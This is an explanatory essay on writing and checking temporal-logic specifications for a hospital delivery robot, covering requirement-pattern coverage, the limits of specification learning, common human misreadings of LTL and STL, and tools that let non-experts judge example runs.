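
| Wish | Nearest pattern | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery within ten minutes | A delivery eventually follows every pickup | Only without the deadline |
| The sooner the better | None | No |
| At least 0.25 m from people | Never be too close, treated as a place to avoid | Yes |
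| More distance where that adds little time | None | No |
| At most three trips per charge | At most three trips in the whole run | Only if charging doesn't reset the count |
| Out of the quiet corridor at night unless an alarm sounds | At night without an alarm, be somewhere else | Yes |
| A touch in at most one delivery in a thousand | None | No |

The catalogue covers two of the seven wishes, or 29%. If the list of wishes came from a file of LTL and STL formulas, it would contain only the deadline, the minimum distance, the trip limit and the corridor rule, and coverage would be two of four, or 50%. An assessor who ignored the deadline and the reset would count all four as covered and report 100%. Replacing the contact rule with "never touch anyone" would add a fifth wish that also matches a template, so the assessor would still report 100%.

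### What counts as a match

Loose matching also affects the oldest large survey, *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, 1999). The researchers collected 555 specifications of software and hardware from published papers, other researchers and students, and found that 511 (92%) matched their patterns. Of these, 49 matched only because the researchers accepted two new variants of a pattern. Without those 49, coverage is 83%. The 511 also include about ten specifications that were clearly wrong, which the researchers counted according to what the writer seemed to have meant.

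Having a catalogue may also change what people write. The researchers, their collaborators and their students wrote 139 of the specifications after the pattern system existed, and all of them matched. Leaving them out lowers coverage to 89%. But the group also wrote more of the specifications that failed to match than outsiders did.

Three simple patterns, "always", "never" and "every request gets a response", account for about 80% of the 555 specifications, so a catalogue can reach high coverage with very few patterns. Only one specification limits how often something may happen, as the hospital's battery rule does. Removing the pattern for such limits would lower coverage by 0.2 percentage points, but a hospital that needs the battery rule could not express it.

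Etumi, Taylor and Farrell (2025), in *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions*, tested an extended version of the 2019 catalogue in a new field. They collected 116 requirements from publications about spacecraft and related systems:

- 41 fitted an existing pattern, or 35%.
- 52 needed a variant of one, for example a rule that applies only in a certain operating mode. Counting these raises coverage to 80%.
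- The other 23 needed one of five new patterns, a variant of a new pattern, or a form that the researchers left for later study.

Even a requirement that fits a template may include details that weren't in the original. In one source, the probability of an aircraft leaving the taxiway had to be "extremely low", which the researchers wrote as at most 0.001. For most requirements with no stated timing, they also had to infer it.

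They then interviewed five experts, who named needs that were mostly missing from the sample: probabilities, time limits, recovery from faults, and rules about every robot in a group. Only two of the 116 requirements involved a probability. Published requirements therefore seem to underrepresent the kinds plain LTL handles worst, although five people are too few to estimate by how much.

### Estimating coverage for one task

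A fair sample would consist of what people ask for before anyone has chosen a logic. In the hospital, nurses, porters and laboratory staff could each write down what they want from the robot in their own words. Complaints and incident reports are also useful, since they often concern requirements that nobody thought to state. Engineers should keep the wishes that seem vague or impossible to formalise, because the purpose of the sample is to count them.

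The templates must be fixed before anyone reads the sample. If a requirement suggests a new template, the engineers can add it, but they then need fresh requirements to measure the improvement. Two people who didn't design the templates should independently try to fill them in, and software can check whether their formulas are equivalent. If they aren't equivalent, the person who made the request has to say which one is right, if either is.

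It helps to sort the results by what would fix each failure:

| Result | What to do |
|---|---|
| A template expresses the requirement | Nothing |
| The logic has a formula, but no template produces it | Add a template |
| The logic has no formula over the available propositions | Add a proposition or signal, or use another logic |
| The requirement has several readings | Ask the person who wrote it |

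Requirements in the last row should stay in the total. Counting them first as covered and then as not covered gives a range, which shows the uncertainty that a single figure would leave out.

A small sample gives an imprecise estimate of coverage. If the templates cover 24 of 30 randomly chosen requirements, the estimated coverage is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 92%. If they cover 80 of 100, the interval is about 71% to 87%. The true uncertainty is larger if many of the requirements come from one ward, because similar requirements tend to succeed or fail together, as they did in the Spectra application with 47 failures.

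The staff should also read the failures one by one, because coverage gives every requirement the same weight. A template that covers 29 of 30 requirements is still unsuitable if the missing one is the limit on touching people.

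## Recognising that the intention lies outside the learner's class

If a template covers 90% of the staff's requirements, the learner cannot return a correct formula for the other 10%. For those, it usually returns some other formula that fits the recordings, and it rarely indicates which requirements are affected.

Suppose the robot should reach the laboratory by the lift or by the ramp. A third route, over the bumpy loading bay, shakes the samples, but no proposition describes it. The staff's intention is F lab ∧ F(lift ∨ ramp). The learner can only join simple clauses with "and", so its class doesn't contain this formula. It keeps every clause that all the demonstrations satisfy.

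With five demonstrations by lift and five by ramp, the learner drops F lift because the ramp runs violate it, drops F ramp because the lift runs violate it, and keeps F lab. F lab also accepts runs through the loading bay, and more demonstrations of the two good routes will not change that.

A learner that tolerates 10% errors can make the opposite mistake when nine demonstrations use the lift and one uses the ramp. Only the ramp run violates F lab ∧ F lift ∧ G ¬ramp, so if the learner returns the strictest formula within its tolerance, it bans a route that the staff demonstrated.

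### Four symptoms

| Symptom | Other possible cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| No formula fits the labels | A wrong label | Ask again about the conflicting runs |
| The formula grows with each batch of recordings | Wrong labels, or too few recordings so far | See whether the growth stops |
| The errors fall on one kind of run | A faulty sensor on that route | Ask whether the staff meant those labels |
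| The errors stay within the noise allowance | Ordinary noise | Lower the allowance and compare the results |

The clearest sign that the intention lies outside the learner's class is that no formula in the class fits all the labels. This happens if the staff accept a lift run and a ramp run but reject an otherwise identical run over the loading bay. If the labels are right, those three runs prove that the intention is outside the class. Demonstrations alone can never prove this, because the formula "true" fits any number of accepted runs.

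Learned formulas typically grow when the learner can join as many parts as it needs. For example, the verdict of a combination of m directed formulas can change at most m times as a run grows. If a day has ten calls, each answered before the next, and the recording so far is labelled after every call and every answer, the labels change 19 times, so the learned formula needs at least 19 parts. With 20 calls it needs at least 39, although the staff's rule is still G(call → F answer).

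Clustered errors are easiest to see in a large collection. Suppose 10 of 100 accepted runs use the ramp, and the learned formula wrongly rejects three runs, all of which use the ramp. If errors fell on runs at random, all three would be ramp runs in only about one in 1,350 collections. But someone has to think of sorting the runs by route to notice the pattern, and anyone who tries enough ways of sorting them will find some clusters by chance.

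In the example with nine lift runs, lowering the noise allowance exposes the problem. The learner bans the ramp when the allowance is 10%, but ignores the route when it is zero. When one recording changes the result this much, there is good reason to ask the staff about that recording.

### Learners that treat the mismatch as noise

Bayesian learners can hide a mismatch even without an explicit error allowance. Each time a demonstration satisfies a formula, the learner of Shah and colleagues doubles the formula's weight once for every clause. One violating demonstration cancels only four satisfying ones.

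In a rough calculation for the nine lift runs and one ramp run, F lab has one clause and fits all ten, so its weight is 2¹⁰. F lab ∧ F lift ∧ G ¬ramp has three clauses and fits nine. Subtracting four for the violation leaves five, and multiplying by the three clauses gives a weight of 2¹⁵, which is 32 times as large. Unless the learner's initial assumptions outweigh this difference, it ranks the formula that bans the ramp higher.

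Something similar happened in a real experiment, although there the true formula was in the class. After 71 demonstrations of laying a dinner table, the top-ranked formula from one version of the learner required the fork to be placed before the spoon. The task did not require this order, and four of the demonstrations did not follow it.

For a simulated task where some places could be visited in any order, the researchers left out the version of their learner that considers only complete sequences, because its class did not contain the true formula. They knew this because they had written the formula themselves, but a hospital would have no such formula to check against.

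The learner's confidence is not a reliable guide either. In a later simulation, Shah and colleagues compared a learner that used only demonstrations with one that also asked a teacher for verdicts. Both ended up about equally certain, but the first learner's formulas were further from the truth. The researchers suggest that repeated, identical demonstrations made it confident in formulas that were too strict.

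People watching the robot may not notice that its formula is too strict. In the same paper, six people taught a robot to lay a table on which the knife and fork were optional. The robot ranked the true formula first for only two of them, yet it never laid the table incorrectly in its final demonstrations. Similarly, a robot that never uses the ramp behaves acceptably until the lift breaks down.

#### Correcting the recordings

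The method in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* can hide a mismatch even more completely, because it allows for errors in the recordings as well as in the labels. A formula fits a recorded run if it correctly classifies at least one run that differs from the recording in at most k true-or-false values. The method still returns the smallest formula within its error allowance.

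Suppose the lift sensor may be wrong once in each run. A ramp run then counts as satisfying F lift, because changing one value puts the robot in the lift for a moment. F lift fits every lift and ramp run this way, and it still rejects the loading bay. The method therefore reports no errors and never reaches the longer formula F(lift ∨ ramp), even though its class includes "or".

If the method may treat any value as wrong, the one-symbol formula "lift" fits any set of labels. The formula requires the robot to start in the lift, so changing one value in the first state is enough to make it true or false. Users therefore need to limit which values the method may change, or require certain propositions to appear in the formula, as the paper allows.

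The paper reports ten tests, with permitted error fractions between 14% and 25%. The learned formulas were generally closer to the truth than those from the comparison methods, but none was equivalent to the true formula. In one test, the true rule was that the air conditioning must come on in the next step whenever the room is hot and occupied. The method returned G(AC → occupied), which lets the air conditioning stay off in a hot, occupied room. LTL can express all ten true rules, so a result within the error allowance doesn't show whether the intention was in the class.

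#### Comparing a formula with "true"

*Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) provides a partial check. For each candidate formula, the program models a demonstrator who favours actions that satisfy it, then calculates how probable the demonstrations would be. It compares this probability with the probability under the formula "true", where the demonstrator acts at random. If no candidate makes the demonstrations much more probable than "true" does, the class probably lacks the right formula.

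But a formula can make the demonstrations far more probable than "true" does and still omit part of the intended task. In their experiment, an agent on a grid had to reach a recharging tile within ten steps, avoid lava, and dry off before recharging if it got wet. From six unlabelled demonstrations, one of them a failure, the program correctly ranked the full task highest among eight candidates. The runner-up had no rule about lava, but it still made the demonstrations about three million times as probable as "true" did. If the full task had been missing from the list, the program would have returned a formula that allows lava, and the support for it would have looked overwhelming.

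### Asking about runs on which formulas disagree

An interactive learner can choose informative runs instead of relying on whatever the staff recorded. In the experiments by Roy and Huang, a teacher first labels ten runs. The program lists every formula within its size limit that fits the labels and takes a smallest one as its hypothesis. It then repeats these steps:

1. Pick another candidate, called a rival, and search for a run that only one of the two formulas accepts.
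2. If no such run exists, the formulas are equivalent, so discard the rival without asking anything.
3. Otherwise, ask the teacher to label the run and remove every candidate that gives the wrong verdict. If this removes the hypothesis, the rival takes its place.

The program stops when it can't distinguish any remaining candidate from the hypothesis.

In Roy and Huang's tests, the program identified all 36 targets in each of five repetitions. Twenty of the targets were tested with unrestricted runs and 16 in simulated environments such as an office and a taxi service. The program never needed more than 22 labels beyond the first ten, and the largest of these searches took about 11 seconds.

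The guarantee behind this result has a short proof. Every question removes at least one group of equivalent formulas, so the questions must end. All remaining candidates are then equivalent to the hypothesis, and the target is among them because correct labels never remove it.

The proof requires the target to be in the learner's class, and the size limit in the tests guaranteed that it was. The simulated teacher also never mislabelled a run, and each of its intentions could be written as a formula.

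The program's questions can't reveal that the intention is outside the class. Each question concerns a run on which the hypothesis and a rival disagree, so one of them always fits the teacher's answer and remains a candidate. The program reports failure only if the ten initial labels rule out every formula.

In the lift and ramp example, suppose an interactive learner can only join simple clauses with "and", and the teacher has accepted a run by each route. Every remaining candidate then accepts a run through the loading bay. Because the candidates all agree about that run, the learner never asks about it, though it is the one run that would show that the intention lies outside the learner's class.

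#### What happened when hints excluded the target

One of Roy and Huang's experiments comes close to testing this case. The researchers gave the program wrong hints, so that the first class it searched did not contain the target as written. The program widens its search only if no formula in that first class fits:

| Wrong hint | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Wrong type of rule, unrestricted runs | 74 of 100 |
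| Wrong type of rule, simulated environments | 43 of 80 |
| Wrong specific requirement, unrestricted runs | 58 of 100 |

In all the other runs, the program returned a formula that agreed with all the teacher's labels but was not equivalent to the target. Some of these mistakes were harmless. For example, it once returned F G a instead of G F a, and the two formulas differ only on a trace with no states.

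### Testing on fresh runs

A fresh run, chosen without regard to the candidates, can reveal a problem that the program's own questions can't. After a complete search, all remaining candidates are equivalent, so if the teacher's label for a fresh run contradicts the hypothesis, it contradicts all of them. In that case, either a label is wrong or the intention lies outside the class.

This conclusion depends on the search being complete. Roy and Huang also tried a faster version that compares the hypothesis with only three rivals per round. It found the target in 64 to 100 of 100 tests on unrestricted runs and in 40 to 64 of 80 tests in environments, depending on how the program ordered the rivals. When this version fails a fresh test, it may simply have stopped too early.

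Passing random tests gives a weaker, statistical guarantee even if the intention is outside the class. If the formula is wrong on more than a fraction ε of runs, the probability that it agrees with the teacher on P random runs is at most (1 − ε)ᴾ, which is less than e^(−εP). With 60 tests and ε = 0.05, the bound is about 5%, so a formula that passes is wrong on at most 5% of such runs, with 95% confidence.

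"Such runs" is an important restriction. Among the formulas that the faster version got wrong, random tests worked very well on unrestricted runs and badly in environments:

| | Wrong formulas | Caught within 60 tests | Caught within 300 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted runs | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| Simulated environments | 135 | 3 | 21 |

The formulas that went undetected were wrong on at most about 0.2% of random runs. In the office, an agent that moves at random seldom completes the errand, so most random runs provide little evidence about the rule. A hospital that tests its corridor rule on random nights would have the same problem if alarms are rare. Its tests should deliberately include alarms, unusual routes and runs that the formula rejects.

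Another test is to search a larger class. If the learner may use "or", F lab ∧ F(lift ∨ ramp) becomes a candidate. This formula and F lab classify the loading bay run differently, so an interactive learner now has a reason to ask about that run. But the time and memory needed rise quickly as the search grows. When Roy and Huang raised the size limit from 8 to 9 for one target, the program generated 31.4 million formulas and needed 70 seconds and 3.4 GB of memory.

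### When examples fit only one formula

Staff may feel reassured if only one formula in the class fits their examples, and ten Cate and colleagues study when this is possible. A set of labelled runs *uniquely characterises* a formula if every formula in the class that fits the labels is equivalent to it.

The formula brakes ∧ X brakes requires the robot to have its brakes on in the first two states. If formulas can contain only "next" and "and", three examples characterise it: an accepted run with the brakes on in both states, and the two rejected runs with the brakes on in only one. But the staff may have meant "brakes on in the first two states, unless the robot starts in its dock". If the robot isn't docked in any of the examples, this rule gives the same three labels. A learner without "or" would return the wrong formula, and no other formula in its class would fit the examples.

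Allowing "or" removes that certainty, because both rules then fit. Ten Cate and colleagues classify the fragments of LTL on finite runs by which operators they allow. They find only six maximal combinations of operators for which a finite set of examples can characterise every formula. None of these contains "until", and none contains both "and" and "or". Even combining "eventually" with "and" produces formulas that can't be characterised this way, because no finite set of examples separates F(p ∧ q), which requires p and q at the same moment, from all the formulas that require p and q to alternate some fixed number of times.

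A weaker property holds for all of LTL on finite runs. There is a learner that can return any formula from some finite set of examples and then keep that answer as more correct labels arrive. One such learner goes through all formulas in a fixed order and returns the first that fits. Other learners may return something else from the same examples, and choosing the right set requires already knowing the target.

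### What labels can't show

Extra operators help only if the intention is a yes-or-no rule. Suppose two nurses, Ana and Ben, both accept a delivery exactly when it takes at most ten minutes and stays at least 0.25 m from people. Among these deliveries, Ana prefers the fastest and Ben prefers those that stay furthest from people.

A learner cannot distinguish Ana from Ben, however many labels they give it. It knows nothing about either nurse at the start, so its first question is the same for both. They accept the same runs, so they give the same answer. Each later question depends only on the earlier questions and answers, so it is also the same for both nurses, and so is their answer. By induction, the learner gets the same labels from both and returns the same result. If that result is a ranking, it is wrong for at least one of them.

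Random choices by the learner don't help, because the argument applies to each possible sequence of choices. A richer class doesn't help either. A learner that can return WSTL formulas could represent both nurses' preferences, but the labels give it no basis for choosing between them.

Demonstrations can reveal more, since Ana would probably demonstrate fast routes and Ben wide ones. But a learner that searches for a yes-or-no formula may turn Ben's habit into a rule. If he always stays at least 0.8 m from people, it may return G(d ≥ 0.8) and reject deliveries that he would accept.

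### Evidence beyond labels

One comparison between two deliveries is enough to distinguish Ana's preferences from Ben's. The first delivery takes three minutes and passes someone at 0.30 m, and the second takes ten seconds longer but stays 0.80 m away. Ana chooses the first and Ben the second. A learner can use such comparisons to set the weights in a WSTL formula, but only if the formula can represent the person's ranking.

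Labels on single deliveries can't show how much risk a person accepts. Suppose one manager tolerates a touch in one delivery in 1,000 and another in one in 10,000. Both reject every delivery with a touch and accept every delivery without one, so their labels are identical. The simplest remedy is to ask each manager what rate they tolerate. They could also judge long records instead of single deliveries. A record of 10,000 deliveries with five touches is within the first manager's limit but not the second's.

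A user's reasons for rejecting a run can show what kind of formula is missing from the class. If a nurse rejects the loading-bay run because "it should have used the lift or the ramp", an engineer can see that the class needs "or". In Roy and Huang's program, users give reasons of five types: something happened that should not have, something required is missing, events came in the wrong order, a task is unfinished, or something happened too often or not often enough. All five lead to yes-or-no formulas. "It was fine, but it could have been quicker" fits none of them, which suggests that the nurse has a preference rather than a rule.

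However, an answer that fits none of the types is only weak evidence that the intention lies outside the class. The simulated teacher found no matching type for 10 of the 20 targets with unrestricted runs, although all of those targets were ordinary LTLf formulas in the class.

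## Checking a formula with the person who set the task

When staff disagree with a formula's verdict, the logic may be unable to express the intention, or someone may have written or read the formula wrongly. A nurse watching the robot can't tell which has happened, but a mistake calls for a new formula, while a limit of the logic calls for new propositions or another logic.

### The kitchen and the office

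Suppose a robot must visit the kitchen, then the office. Menghi and colleagues describe an expert who writes

F(kitchen ∧ F office)

This formula requires a visit to the kitchen with a visit to the office after it, but it doesn't forbid an earlier visit to the office. If the robot must not enter the office before it has been to the kitchen, a correct formula is

F(kitchen ∧ F office) ∧ (¬office U kitchen)

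LTL could therefore express the intention, and the expert made a mistake. But if the original request was to "visit the kitchen and the office", the order may not matter at all. Three short runs show how the possible formulas differ:

| Run | F kitchen ∧ F office | F(kitchen ∧ F office) | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, office | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Office, kitchen | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
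| Office, kitchen, office | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |

The person's verdicts on the last two runs are enough to choose between these formulas. If they accept the second run and reject the third, all three formulas are wrong.

Experts do make this mistake. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked people to write "the red light is on in exactly one state" in LTL. A typical wrong answer was F(red ∧ X G ¬red), which also allows the light to be on in earlier states. Fifteen students and two formal methods researchers made this kind of error, apparently because they expected "eventually" to refer to the first red state.

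*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) pairs the instruction "Swing by landmark 1 before ending up in the red room" with the formula F(landmark ∧ F red). The formula allows the robot to pass through the red room before reaching the landmark, which may be harmless, but it also allows the robot to leave the red room afterwards and end up somewhere else.

### How often people get formulas wrong

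Greenman and Saarinen's group began their research after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL in a talk and the audience didn't notice. They drafted questions with a class of 90 students and then tested three more groups. A later study, by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, tested four groups. Three answered questions about the differences between LTL and LTLf, and the fourth, a US class, answered questions about LTL before and after a lecture. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers:

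| Group | Describing a formula in English | Writing a formula from English |
|---|---|---|
| **2022 study** | | |
| Class of 57 logic students | 23 | 47 |
| 29 researchers who had used LTL | 15 | 28 |
| 11 students thinking aloud | 24 | 47 |
| **Later study, LTL and LTLf** | | |
| 22 UK students, 2023 | 16 | 21 |
| 18 UK students, 2024 | 16 | 25 |
| 24 people from an LTLf research symposium | 20 | 34 |
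| **Later study, LTL only** | | |
| US class before any lecture on LTL (31 students) | 48 | 66 |
| Same class after a lecture (24 students) | 39 | 63 |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the questions varied, but writing a formula was harder than reading one in every row. Judging whether a given run satisfies a formula was easier than either, with error rates between 2% and 27% in the later study.

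Several misconceptions came up repeatedly, and each could affect the hospital's rules:

- Some people think ¬corridor U lab is true of a robot that avoids the corridor forever and never reaches the laboratory. In fact, "until" requires the robot to arrive. Half of the 57-student class and nine of the 11 students thinking aloud made this kind of error.
- Others think "until" requires its first part to become false when the second becomes true. The formula motor_on U destination lets the motor keep running after arrival, although the English sentence suggests that it stops.
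- The most common writing error in the 2022 study was leaving out "always". Without it, (night ∧ ¬alarm) → ¬corridor restricts only the first state.
- Some people write "and" when they mean "and then". The formula pickup ∧ deliver requires both in the same state.
- Beginners sometimes read XXX charger as three states at the charger, but it concerns only the state three steps ahead.

Finite runs can cause further mistakes. Suppose a formula requires the robot to charge after every trip and then make another trip, G(trip → X(charge ∧ X trip)). Each trip requires another one two states later, so no finite run with a trip can satisfy it. In the later study, participants missed this consequence in seven answers about a formula of the same form.

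People also misjudge what the logic can express. In seven answers in the 2022 study, participants said a sentence could not be expressed in LTL when it could. In six answers in the later study, participants gave F G green as an LTL formula for "green is on in the final state", although LTL's infinite runs have no final state. Asking an expert whether a formula exists is therefore an unreliable way to tell the two failures apart.

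### Approving a formula by reading it

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested whether people can check a specification by reading it. Their 62 participants each saw 30 combinations of an STL specification and a capture-the-flag game on a grid. For each one, they had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some could lose, or no plan could meet it. On average, they got 45% right.

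Participants saw specifications as formulas, indented English or decision trees. They tended to prefer the English, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats. People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were about as confident when wrong as when right.

Participants also approved specifications more often than they rejected them, both when a specification guaranteed a win and when it allowed a loss and should have been rejected. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have found one winning plan and stopped looking. A nurse who approved a formula after imagining one good delivery would be making the same mistake.

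*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up with 55 people, some of whom constructed example runs before answering. The questions had only two possible answers, and average accuracy was 62% for people who just read the specification, 66% for those who constructed runs, and 67% for those whose runs were also checked by software. The differences weren't statistically significant. Of the runs that software didn't check, 34% violated the specification they were meant to satisfy.

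One participant took the better approach of imagining that the robot was trying to lose. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could search for such cases and show them to people. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a tool that does part of this, the STL Debugger, which generates a signal that satisfies a formula so the user can see whether the formula allows something unintended. The researchers found it useful even for people with a background in logic.

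Both experiments used a game with a fixed goal, and most participants were new to the task. Hospital staff know their work much better, but their goals are less clearly defined than winning a game.

### When a language model writes the formula

A language model can write formulas for staff, but somebody still has to check them. A model could help with this by explaining the formulas. Halili, Spoletini and Grubb (2025), in *Augmenting, Not Replacing*, had students interpret LTL formulas with and without descriptions written by a model, and used the results to improve their prompt. However, an explanation can contain the same misunderstanding as the formula, and the English versions in Siu's experiment didn't measurably improve accuracy.

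With other tools, people judge runs instead. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues) describes PICK, in which a language model proposes several formulas, typically about four. PICK shows the user runs that some of the formulas accept and others reject, and it removes a formula once it contradicts two of the user's answers. It selects a formula only if the user has accepted at least one run that the formula also accepts.

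Novices using PICK did as well on LTL as people trained in it. In *Eventually, Understanding*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) report that people with almost no knowledge of LTL judged a median of eight runs to choose among three formulas, and 13 to choose among nine.

Requiring two contradictions before rejecting a formula protects against mistaken judgments, but it can also miss an exception. If the staff judge only one run with a collapsed patient, a formula that gets that run wrong can still be chosen.

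*Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) presents ARTEMIS, a tool that makes each run simpler to judge. A language model splits a requirement into parts and translates them into a restricted form of English that software can convert into logic. The user then judges short runs for each part. For example, "exceeding sensor limits" might trigger a response only the first time or every time, and a run that distinguishes between these readings needs few variables.

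ARTEMIS also picks runs that each eliminate about half of the remaining candidates, so narrowing 16 candidates to one takes about four verdicts, whereas comparing them in pairs could take 15. On five sets of real requirements, its translations were 1.57 times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

Verdicts on runs can be wrong too. Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) warn in *Choose, Don't Label* that labelled examples are often error-prone and may miss what the user wants. In their method for clarifying programs, the user chooses from a few general behaviours instead. For the corridor rule, an engineer could ask whether a robot that is inside when the alarm stops should leave at once, finish its errand or wait for instructions.

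### A procedure for the hospital

The staff can check the robot's rules without reading formulas. An engineer shows them runs, perhaps as animations on a floor plan, and records their answers and reasons.

#### Near misses

The engineer starts with runs just inside and just outside each rule, without revealing which is which:

| Rule | Formula accepts | Formula rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute deadline | The sample arrives at 9:55 | The sample arrives at 10:05 |
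| Distance of 0.25 m | The robot passes someone at 0.26 m | A visitor steps back, and the distance is 0.24 m for a second |
| Three trips per charge | A fourth trip follows one minute on the charger | A fourth trip starts without charging, but the battery is at 80% |
| Quiet corridor | The robot enters during an alarm and leaves before it stops | The robot is still inside a second after the alarm stops |

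The formula is too loose if the staff reject a run in the middle column, and too strict if they accept one in the last column. Their reasons also matter, because someone who accepts the fourth trip at 80% may care about the battery level and have named three trips only as a rough guide.

For measured quantities, software can find near misses by searching for runs with robustness close to zero, as Hurley and colleagues suggest. This won't reliably find mistakes about order, because a robot can visit the office too early and still satisfy the faulty formula by a wide margin. For those mistakes, the engineer can borrow a method from Prasad and colleagues, who alter formulas to match known misconceptions. For example, removing "always" from the delivery rule allows a run in which the robot delivers the first sample but not the second.

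#### Pairs of accepted runs

Next, the staff compare runs they have accepted, such as a two-minute delivery and a nine-minute one, or a direct route and a slightly longer one that stays further from people. If they consistently prefer one, a yes-or-no formula leaves out that preference. If they don't care, the formula needs no score for that difference.

#### Unforeseen circumstances

The engineer then takes a run the staff have already judged and adds a fact that no proposition records. For example, the robot enters the quiet corridor at night without an alarm, but this time a patient has collapsed there. If the staff change their verdict, the propositions leave out something that matters. Porters and incident reports are good sources of such cases. The engineer can also ask the staff what would make a rejected run acceptable, since they may think of circumstances the engineer would miss.

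#### Frequencies of failure

Finally, the engineer states how often each kind of failure would happen. At 50 deliveries a day, one touch in a thousand deliveries means about 18 touches a year. Staff who agreed to the first figure may object to the second, which would show that they hadn't pictured what the limit allows. Doing the same for the distance rule may show that by "at least 0.25 m" the staff meant "almost always at least 0.25 m". The engineer should also describe how hard the touches are, because the staff may tolerate 18 light brushes but not one fall.

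### Telling the two failures apart

The engineer can now check whether *any* formula over the available propositions reproduces all the staff's verdicts. If the current formula doesn't but another short one does, and that one also fits the staff's verdicts on new runs, someone probably made a mistake in writing or reading the current formula. The kitchen-and-office formula is an example.

If the staff give different verdicts on two runs with identical records, no formula can fit both verdicts. For example, the corridor run has the same record with or without the collapsed patient, showing only a robot in the corridor at night with no alarm. Adding the proposition "medical emergency" separates the two runs if the robot can detect an emergency or somebody can tell it about one.

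When all the records differ, a formula can always fit the verdicts by listing the cases one by one. The engineer should therefore watch for a formula that keeps growing as new cases arrive, which may mean that the rule needs a feature the logic lacks.

The test should also cover preferences and tolerated frequencies, since a formula can fit every verdict on single runs and still miss both.

### When the answers change

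One objection to this procedure is that people may work out what they want only as they see cases. A nurse might accept the run in which the visitor steps back, then start rejecting such runs after seeing five similar ones. The final formula would then depend partly on the order of the questions, and the nurse may never have had a fixed intention for it to capture.

Prasad and colleagues, who developed PICK, list three possible reasons for a user rejecting every candidate: the user made a slip, the model proposed no correct formula, or the user's wishes are inconsistent. In early trials with regular expressions, one contradiction was enough to remove a candidate, and many participants eliminated all of them. The developers then raised the limit to two contradictions, and PICK also lets users change earlier answers.

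The engineer can check whether a nurse's answers have changed by repeating some early runs at the end, in a different order and without showing her first answers. If she says she misread the animation, her first answer was a slip. If she gives a new reason, such as having forgotten about patients with walking frames, she has learned something about her own requirements. In that case, the engineer should use her later answer and ask again about similar runs.

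Sometimes the answers go back and forth for no reason anyone can give. This is most likely near a boundary. A nurse may waver between 0.24 m and 0.26 m but always reject 0.05 m and accept 1 m. Her intention is stable enough to rule out many formulas, but not to fix the exact threshold. The hospital has to choose one, and should record it as the hospital's choice so that nobody later mistakes it for something the nurse said.

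Someone also has to decide when people disagree. Mendoza and colleagues call a requirement ambiguous if different experts find formulas with different meanings plausible. If a nurse would send the robot to a collapsed patient but the night manager would keep it out of the corridor, asking either of them more questions won't settle the hospital's rule.

Repeating runs also guards against a wrong diagnosis. If the nurse gives different verdicts on two runs with identical records, a proposition may be missing. But if the nurse gives different verdicts on the same run, with the same circumstances described, no new proposition about the run can explain the difference. The engineer should therefore repeat both runs before adding a sensor.
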